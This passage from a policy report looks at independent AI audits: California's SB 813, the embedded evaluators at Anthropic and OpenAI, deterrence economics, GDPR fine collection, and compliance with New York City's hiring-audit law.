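The bill did little to ensure that certifiers would be strict. The Judiciary Committee noted that the bill set no threshold for independence from the AI industry and let certifiers audit their own independence each year. The attorney general couldn't modify a certifier's plan. A certifier could tailor its plan to one part of the AI market and still certify products outside it. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, believed that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers.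 The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers to be cautious about who certifies that companies are making a good-faith effort.

A certifier that approved a dangerous product would risk its whole business, because the attorney general could revoke its designation. But revocation would come after the injury, and the victim would still face the developer's defense in court.

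A narrower defense answers the objection better. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that McNerney changed the defense to a rebuttable presumption in May 2025. A court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could still win by proving otherwise. How much this helps depends on how often victims could prove carelessness. In the hospital example, the company would still save money by buying the shallow audit and skipping the tests unless patients could recover more than 65% of their losses. That would be difficult if the company held the evidence of its carelessness.

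The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured plaintiffs, both opposed the original bill. McNerney removed the presumption when he rewrote the bill in January 2026.

### The law that California passed

By the summer of 2026, SB 813 centered instead on a new state commission that would write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would set out how auditors should check whether an AI system met state law's safety, reliability and security requirements. An "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that went substantially further and could demonstrate good results. Ordinary auditors could check the minimum standard, while IVOs would specialize in the advanced one.

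The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9 contains neither standard, because McNerney had removed both, along with the commission, on August 24. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. That is closer to the management audit behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than to a test of what a product does. After these cuts, the bill passed easily, by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and with no votes against it in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

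The law mostly concerns auditors. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide what an auditor has to show to become an IVO and how the agency will suspend or remove one for reasons such as misleading audit reports or conflicts of interest. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also set up working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

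No company has to hire an IVO. The only remaining legal reward for doing so is that, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the audit to the jury, and the plaintiff can argue that it was shallow. This largely answers the objection about shallow audits, but it also makes the reward small and hard to predict.

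The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the August changes but still opposed the bill. It said the text doesn't specify who formally identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether one applies. It also argued that companies might feel compelled to get audits defensively, and asked for a clause preventing plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit to prove negligence. The final law has no such clause, though it rules out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard. If the group is right about the pressure on companies, the law may encourage audits more than its text suggests.

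The group also called it premature to designate auditors before lawmakers had decided which uses of AI need an audit. Yet other business groups had opposed compulsory audits partly because there were too few qualified auditors. A state that accepts both arguments will neither designate auditors nor require audits, because each step has to wait for the other. SB 813 at least starts by designating auditors, and a later law could require companies to use them.

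Other legislatures are also moving cautiously. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) orders a study of whether the state should develop a framework for IVOs, with a report due by November 1, 2026. The legislature's technology commission must consider whether anybody can measure the risks, what other states do and how much a framework would cost. If the commission favors a framework, it must also examine whether a state agency could license IVOs. The act uses almost the same test as an early version of SB 813, "best practices for the prevention of personal injury and property damage", but offers no protection from lawsuits. Connecticut has chosen a pilot, which could provide evidence that a feasibility study can't, such as whether companies volunteer. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would instead require large frontier developers to hire licensed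 IVOs.

### Publication as a sanction

Some AI companies have given outside evaluators access without any of these rewards. They gain credibility but risk an evaluator publishing something damaging. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

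Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

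Since August, METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

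Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other AI developers move faster.

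The right to redact anything non-public is broader than what Anthropic had proposed for everyone in June. The law it suggested would have required evaluators to protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture or cost, but otherwise left them generally free to publish. The actual redactions may all have been of such confidential information, but outsiders cannot check.

The report still alarmed some people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Publication works as a sanction mainly by informing people who can put pressure on the company. It is a weak sanction if its readers can't judge the evidence or act on it.

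### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

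Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team of six spends four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four, so they make the clearest comparison with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with pre-approved employees |
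| Publication | Its own conclusions, with no company veto | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information, in the November report | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it | How redactions and other restrictions affect its conclusions |

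The largest difference is in how the evaluators may talk to staff. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

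Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the program as a voluntary step but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's promise.

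### If the company withdraws access

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considered METR too small and too close to the company, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR's refusal of payment removes one conflict of interest but doesn't address these social ties.

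If a company withdrew access, an evaluator couldn't demand documents, order the company to delay a model or impose a penalty. It could stop vouching for the company and, where its agreement allowed, say publicly what it had been unable to examine. For this kind of reason, Apollo negotiated the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. The company would then have to explain why it had broken a public promise, but that embarrassment might do it less harm than a damaging report.

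Outsiders who want the missing evidence also have to ask the company. On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a committee in Britain's House of Commons, requested METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused on December 4. Its head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

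## When does the threat of a fine change what a company does?

An evaluator that a company invites in can embarrass it but can't make it pay a penalty, as an attorney general or a regulator often can. Since 1968, economists have had a simple model of how the threat of a fine works. Most of the evidence on companies comes from pollution, where regulators have imposed fines for decades and many factories must report what they emit. No comparable study of AI companies and their audits appears to exist. The nearest substitute is the record of fines under EU data protection law, including some against AI companies.

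### The expected penalty

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person breaks the law if doing so looks better than any other use of the same time and money. Offenders in this model have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. If an offense brings a gain of Y, the chance of conviction is p and the fine is f, a person indifferent to risk expects to gain Y − pf by offending, and so obeys the law when pf is larger than Y.

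For an audited company, the gain from breaking the law is the cost of compliance that it avoids, C. The chance of punishment has two parts: q, the chance that the audit finds the fault and reports it, and e, the chance that the regulator then acts. Besides the fine, F, the company may suffer other losses, R, such as lost sales. It complies if

C < q × e × (F + R)

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability that the company will have to pay it. Suppose an AI company would have to spend $2 million to repair a fault. The fine is $3 million, which is also the most that Illinois can seek from a large AI developer for a repeat violation. The audit has a 60% chance of exposing the fault, and the regulator acts on half of the reports it receives. The expected penalty is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × $3 million, or $0.9 million. If the company expects no other losses, it saves an average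 of $1.1 million by leaving the fault alone.

| What changes | q | e | F | Expected penalty | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.5 | $3 million | $0.9 million | No |
| The audit always exposes the fault | 1 | 0.5 | $3 million | $1.5 million | No |
| The regulator always acts | 0.6 | 1 | $3 million | $1.8 million | No |
| The regulator always acts and the audit improves slightly | 0.7 | 1 | $3 million | $2.1 million | Yes |
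| The fine more than doubles | 0.6 | 0.5 | $6.7 million | $2.01 million | Yes |

The formula multiplies the chance that an audit finds a violation by the chance that the regulator acts on it, so a low chance of either limits the threat of a fine, even if the other is certain.

The risk of losing sales could also lead the company to comply. If customers leave only when the regulator acts, the company complies only when it could lose about $3.7 million in sales. If customers can read the audit and leave at once, the company loses their business even when the regulator does nothing. The expected penalty is then q × (e × F + R), and about $1.8 million in lost sales is enough to make the company comply.

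An order to repair the fault also matters, because a company that will pay for the repair anyway gains less by waiting. In the example, the order adds $2 million to what the company pays if the regulator acts, which raises the expected penalty from $0.9 million to $1.5 million.

A company deciding whether to skip an audit will mainly consider the penalty for skipping it. If that penalty is a few hundred dollars, as it is for a first violation of New York City's hiring law, the company has little reason to agree to an audit.

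### Why not just raise the fine?

Becker's model seems to favor rare but very large fines. Catching more offenders costs money, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing, because the money just moves from the offender to the treasury. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. A state with few auditors might therefore prefer to raise F to $6.7 million and leave q and e unchanged.

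Becker noted that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is very severe, so a higher f can lower p. Many people with judicial experience also believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In Becker's model, this is true only of people who like taking risks. A cautious company would react more strongly to the size of the fine, and might comply even when the expected penalty was somewhat less than $2 million.

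A company can also spend money to lower q, the chance of exposure. Suppose it pays $100,000 to prepare a cleaned-up version of its product for the auditor, which cuts q from 60% to 10%. Even with a $6.7 million fine, the expected penalty drops to about $0.34 million, so cheating costs about $0.44 million in total, compared with $2 million for compliance. The fine would have to exceed $38 million to make compliance cheaper. A larger fine for the fault also gives the company more to gain from deceiving the auditor, so a law that raises that fine needs a separate and serious penalty for the deception.

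A company can't pay more than it has. If the company in the example owned only $4 million in assets, its expected penalty could never exceed $1.2 million at the original q and e, however large the fine. A legal cap also limits deterrence. If fines were capped at $3 million, no improvement in auditing could deter a company that saves more than that by breaking the rule, unless it also feared losing something else. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem by tying its caps for large companies to their worldwide turnover.

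Delay also reduces the effective size of a fine. A company that can earn 10% a year on its money would value a $6.7 million fine due in five years at about $4.2 million today. The expected penalty falls to $1.2 million, and the fine would have to be about $10.7 million to have the same effect as an immediate $6.7 million fine.

### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case where a fine increased the behavior it punished. The difficulties above don't predict this, because even a weak fine should reduce that behavior. Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay behind. They counted late arrivals for four weeks without any fine. Six of the centers then fined late parents for twelve weeks, while the other four did not.

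Significantly more parents came late after the fine began. When the centers dropped it, lateness did not go back down.

One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teacher, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini give more weight to a different explanation, that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often and learned from the fine that the consequence was mild. The fine's terms may have encouraged this. Living Economics, a teaching site, notes that the charge was the same however late a parent was, appeared on the monthly bill and carried little stigma.

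The result from ten day-care centers may not apply to a company with a legal department. Companies already treat many legal risks as costs, so they may have less of a sense of obligation for a fine to weaken, but they do have some. Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 35 studies in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*. They report that all eight studies of motives such as a felt duty to obey the law linked them to better behavior. A small, fixed fine for a missing AI audit could weaken that motive and, like the day-care charge, reassure companies that had feared a worse penalty.

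A company will find it harder to treat penalties as a cost of doing business if the penalty for a second violation is far larger than for the first, or if continued violations lead to an order to withdraw the product.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) built a theory of regulation around this kind of escalation. It arranges the regulator's options in a pyramid. The wide base is persuasion, which *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes as appealing to a company's sense of social responsibility. Warnings and penalties come higher up, and the narrow top holds the sanctions that can put a company out of business. The regulator should start with the least intrusive step and escalate only if that fails, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020). If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes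 cooperative again.

Suppose an audit finds that a hiring tool is biased. The regulator might begin by explaining the problem and asking the vendor for a repair plan. If the vendor did nothing, the regulator would send a formal warning with a deadline, then impose a fine, then a larger one, and finally order the vendor to stop selling the tool.

Starting with a letter lets the regulator save its court cases for companies that ignore it. Suppose 100 companies have the same fault and the regulator can take 20 of them to court each year. If it starts in court, each company has a 20% chance of being sued. If it starts with a letter and 80 companies repair the fault, it can sue all of the other 20. In the formula, e rises from 0.2 to 1 for a company that ignores the letter, with no increase in the regulator's budget.

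Threatening to escalate works only if companies believe that the regulator will do it. The regulator must have severe sanctions, the money to use them and enough political support to withstand a company's response. It also has to deal with the same companies repeatedly and be able to tell whether they did what they promised. Ayres and Braithwaite expected that a regulator with a severe enough last resort would rarely need to use it. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects this "benign big gun" idea as a general rule for social life, but its evidence comes from political conflicts and is of little use for predicting how companies behave.

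Braithwaite acknowledges in *Responsive Regulation*, an overview on his website, that poor countries struggle to move to tougher enforcement against powerful corporations. He suggests that a weak regulator bring in other organizations to add pressure. A small country, even a rich one, could have the same difficulty with one of the largest AI developers, because the developer might prefer to leave the market.

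Other scholars doubt that regulators should base their response on how cooperative a company is. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) compares the pyramid with rival approaches, such as tailoring the response to a company's reasons for breaking the rule or concentrating on the greatest risks. An AI company that doesn't understand the audit standard needs help, while one that has calculated that violations are profitable needs a larger expected penalty, but both may reply politely to the regulator's first letter. And if an audit suggests that a model could cause a catastrophe, working up the pyramid one step at a time would be reckless.

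The theory is far more popular than it is well tested. More than 1,000 journal articles cite the book, but the systematic review in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) narrowed them to 30 to judge whether the approach works. Ishwardat and colleagues describe one study that divided dealings between regulators and companies into six stages. Regulators who cooperated with cooperative companies and coerced defiant ones got better compliance at only two of those stages.

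The evidence is stronger for treating repeat offenders more harshly. American environmental regulators can designate a plant a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated a model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under this system, and used it to calculate what would happen if penalties no longer depended on a plant's record. If total fines stayed the same, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To hold the damage constant, regulators would have to raise fines by 519%.

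These figures come from a simulation of escalating punishment, so they don't show that persuasion works at the base. They do suggest an AI regulator with a limited budget should keep a record of each company's audits and punish a third failure much more than a first. The method needs several years of comparable audits, and most laws that require AI audits are too new to have produced them.

### What fines did to paper mills

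The best-known measurement of a fine's wider effect comes from the American paper industry. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses records on 217 large mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, whether or not an inspector came. The mills committed 423 violations, and regulators in 23 jurisdictions imposed 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000.

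In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state, and the other mills improved almost as much as the one that was fined. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, because when one mill is fined, others conclude that they could be next. The effect faded in the second year, when the estimated drop was about 27%, too imprecise to rule out no effect.

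Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against the lower levels of the pyramid, because the theory doesn't predict that warnings will work without a credible threat of a fine. During the period, 18 jurisdictions issued such notices but only eight imposed fines for these pollutants, so at least ten sent warnings without ever imposing a fine.

Shimshack and Ward accounted for each mill's size and past emissions, the state of the economy and regulators' tendency to inspect mills they suspect. A much cruder comparison gave a similar result, with violation rates 62% lower in years that followed a fine. But regulators did not assign the fines at random, and a regulator that starts to fine companies may also be getting tougher in other ways. The estimate also rests on only 24 fines.

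The mills might also have learned to falsify their reports. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of this by comparing months with and without an inspector present, including after a fine, and found no significant difference. Employees who deliberately falsified reports also risked jail themselves, whereas the fines in the study were imposed on the company.

In the formula, q was close to 1 at these mills, because they reported their own violations, and e was very low. A single fine could change behavior across a state because every mill concluded that e was higher than it had thought. AI companies probably watch their competitors' penalties just as closely, so a regulator's first few fines could have a similar effect. But unlike the mills, AI companies have no agreed method for taking monthly readings of a hiring tool's bias or a model's safety. Where q is low, other companies may respond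 to a fine by hiding their faults from auditors. Because the effect of a fine fades, one well-known fine would also not be enough to keep companies compliant.

### Other evidence on enforcement

Later studies have more mixed results. Of the 12 studies of sanctions that Ishwardat and colleagues found, 6 associated sanctions with better behavior, 3 had mixed results, and 3 found no effect or the reverse. Inspections did somewhat better, with good results in 6 of 9 studies. Both studies of public shaming found that it worked, and in one of them a published list of polluters predicted compliance better than sanctions did. That is encouraging for laws that make companies publish their audits, though it is based on only two studies.

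The review counts studies without weighing their size or quality, and its search was not systematic. Of the 35 studies, 22 took place entirely in the United States. The review provides stronger evidence that results vary than it does about how often fines work.

One of its studies fits poorly with Becker's theory. Companies' beliefs about the chance of detection and the likely penalty had no relation to whether they complied, but companies that saw a higher risk of having a facility closed complied more. If AI companies are similar, they may respond more to the possibility of losing a product than to a fine of equal cost. Five of eight studies also found that larger organizations were less likely to comply, although two found the opposite.

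Shimshack's *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review of research on pollution, workplace safety and tax, concludes that traditional monitoring and enforcement deter violations substantially, but that deterrence can't fully explain how companies behave. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025) points out that American air pollution has fallen even while federal enforcement has declined. It suggests that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may have become better at choosing its cases, and that enforcement is only one of the reasons companies comply.

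Companies may still notice if a regulator cuts back on enforcement. EDGI's *Making America Polluted Again* (2026), a study of EPA records by a group that monitors environmental data, found that enforcement fell in 2025 for almost all of the laws the agency administers. Less enforcement lowers the expected penalty even if the fines in the law stay the same. An AI law can lose its force in the same way when a new attorney general or administration has other priorities.

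### Europe's uncollected fines

Becker's model assumes that a company pays a fine soon after the authorities impose it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how much can happen between the fine and the payment. European authorities have imposed more than €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, reported in Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. Irish authorities imposed over half of that total, and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

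Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by April 20, 2026, and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to its published list, *Fines*. One €17 million payment from Meta made up about 85% of the money collected. Bank of Ireland and Twitter paid more than half of the rest. The smaller payments came from organizations such as universities, local councils and a credit union that paid €5,000.

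The gap exists because, under Irish law, a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal postpones collection until the court has ruled. The €225 million fine that the regulator imposed on WhatsApp in August 2021 was still under appeal more than four and a half years later, and a record €1.2 billion fine imposed on Meta in 2023 was also under appeal at that time. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that appeals account for most of the outstanding cases. Even if these companies eventually pay in full, a five-year wait, at the 10% return used earlier, reduces a fine's present value by more than a third, and an appeal also gives the company a chance of paying nothing.

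Amazon has avoided a large fine by going to court, at least for now. Luxembourg's regulator fined it €746 million in 2021 over its use of personal data for advertising. On March 13, 2026, a court annulled the fine and told the regulator to reassess the case, according to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026). The court agreed that most of the violations were real. It annulled the fine because the regulator had skipped two analyses that EU case law now requires before a fine, according to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026).

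However, the regulator had also ordered Amazon to change its practices. The court noted that Amazon had done so before the hearing, according to CNPD (2026), the regulator's own account. So the order changed Amazon's behavior even though the fine raised no money. It is impossible to tell whether Amazon would have obeyed as readily without €746 million at stake. The case is a reason to let regulators who enforce AI audits order repairs as well as impose fines.

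### OpenAI and Clearview AI

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in the first GDPR penalty over generative AI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024). It also objected that OpenAI had not notified it of a data breach in March 2023.

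OpenAI challenged the order in the court of Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole order on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the order the only final GDPR enforcement action that any European authority had taken over generative AI, so the annulment left none in force.

The court ruled only on jurisdiction and never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by an Italian law firm. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main establishment in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the breach happened, but it acquired one in Ireland during the Italian investigation. The court held that Italy had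 therefore lost the power to decide the case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) describes this as a structural weakness in European enforcement.

On this reasoning, a company that expects a fine from one authority could escape it by setting up an office elsewhere, though the new authority could open its own case. In the formula, e was zero for the Italian fine even though the regulator had investigated for over a year and reached a decision. Where several authorities could enforce an AI audit, lawmakers need to specify which one keeps a case if the company moves.

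Clearview AI, an American company, gave European regulators even less to work with. It collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold access to a search tool built on them. In May 2022 Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal overturned both in 2023. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 but, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026), sent the case back without ruling on whether the fine should stand. That December Clearview got permission to appeal again, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

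Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. Three years later the company had neither paid nor deleted Italians' data as ordered, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. France imposed a further penalty because Clearview ignored its order too, according to *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, by the campaign group Privacy International. A second fine seems unlikely to work on a company that can ignore the first. URM Consulting's *ICO's Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* describes fines as practically unenforceable against companies with no assets in Britain, and mentions criminal proceedings as a possible alternative.

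Few of the leading AI developers could behave like this, because they have offices, staff and paying customers in Europe that a regulator can reach. The risk is greater with a small company that releases a model for anyone to download and has no business in the countries where people use it.

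## Why have so few New York employers published the required audits?

Unlike Clearview, employers in New York City have offices and bank accounts that a regulator can easily reach. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Researchers looked for these audits at 391 employers that autumn and found only 18. There appears to be no public report of the city fining anyone for a missing audit.

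### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. *Null Compliance*, the study of the 391 employers, calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, wrote the rules and postponed enforcement twice.

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or sort people for hiring or promotion, but only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. According to DLA Piper, DCWP's rules say this happens only when the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

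Suppose two employers use Tamarind's software to decide whom to interview. One gives Tamarind's score half the weight and splits the rest between work experience and a recruiter's opinion, so the law covers that employer. The other gives each factor a third, so the score doesn't outweigh the other factors and the employer needs no audit. Applicants can't see the weights at either company.

A covered employer must post a summary of its latest audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the software and which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. DCWP requires this notice at least 10 business days before the employer uses the software. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

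Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* found it unclear whether an employer with several tools or job openings would pay one fine a day or several. Rejected applicants can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

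The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race. An invented tool with 800 applicants shows why:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 |

The tool selects 30% of all men and 25.5% of all women, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio between Black and white applicants is also 0.85. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, and how badly the tool treats Black women is visible only in the figures that combine race and sex.

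An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a few decisions could change its ratio a lot. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, this exception removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

A good ratio can also hide differences between jobs. A tool that favored Black applicants for warehouse work and rejected them for management could have an overall ratio close to 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

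### Eighteen audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit or a notice to candidates. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. After the search, the researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

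In the final count, 18 of the 391 employers (5%) had published audits and 13 (3%) had published notices. Only 11 had published both. Some of the 391 had no openings in New York at the time, but the rates were only slightly higher among the 267 that had openings, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

The students found no audit for 95% of employers, but some of those employers may not have broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It may have posted the audit where the students didn't look. Or it may be breaking the law by not getting an audit, or by getting one and not publishing it. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Notices are even harder to count because employers may send them directly to candidates, and the students didn't apply for any jobs.

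Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some probably had no covered tool. But an employer can decide this privately, and the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge the decision. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law changed its practices without producing an audit.

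The published audits look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and later took it down. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

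Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched more widely and found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months. They had serious difficulty finding them because the city keeps no central register. The larger total doesn't give a compliance rate either, because nobody knows how many employers use covered tools.

### The Comptroller's test calls

The students could only guess, but DCWP could have investigated. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

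One reason was that complaints often didn't reach DCWP. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never got to the agency. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer they were reporting. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP's website gave no clear instructions for complaints about hiring tools and that 311 didn't record most of the test calls under the right subject.

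Even a perfect phone line would have brought in few complaints, because to report a missing audit, an applicant has to know that the employer uses hiring software, that the software influences hiring decisions enough for the law to apply, and that the employer has not published an audit anywhere. The Cornell students had training and up to half an hour per employer, but often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages.

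DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The Comptroller blamed DCWP's failure to follow its own procedures. DCWP hadn't used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

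The 17 are potential violations, and a full investigation might rule some of them out. A more basic problem is that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so DCWP could find poor audits but not employers that had skipped them.

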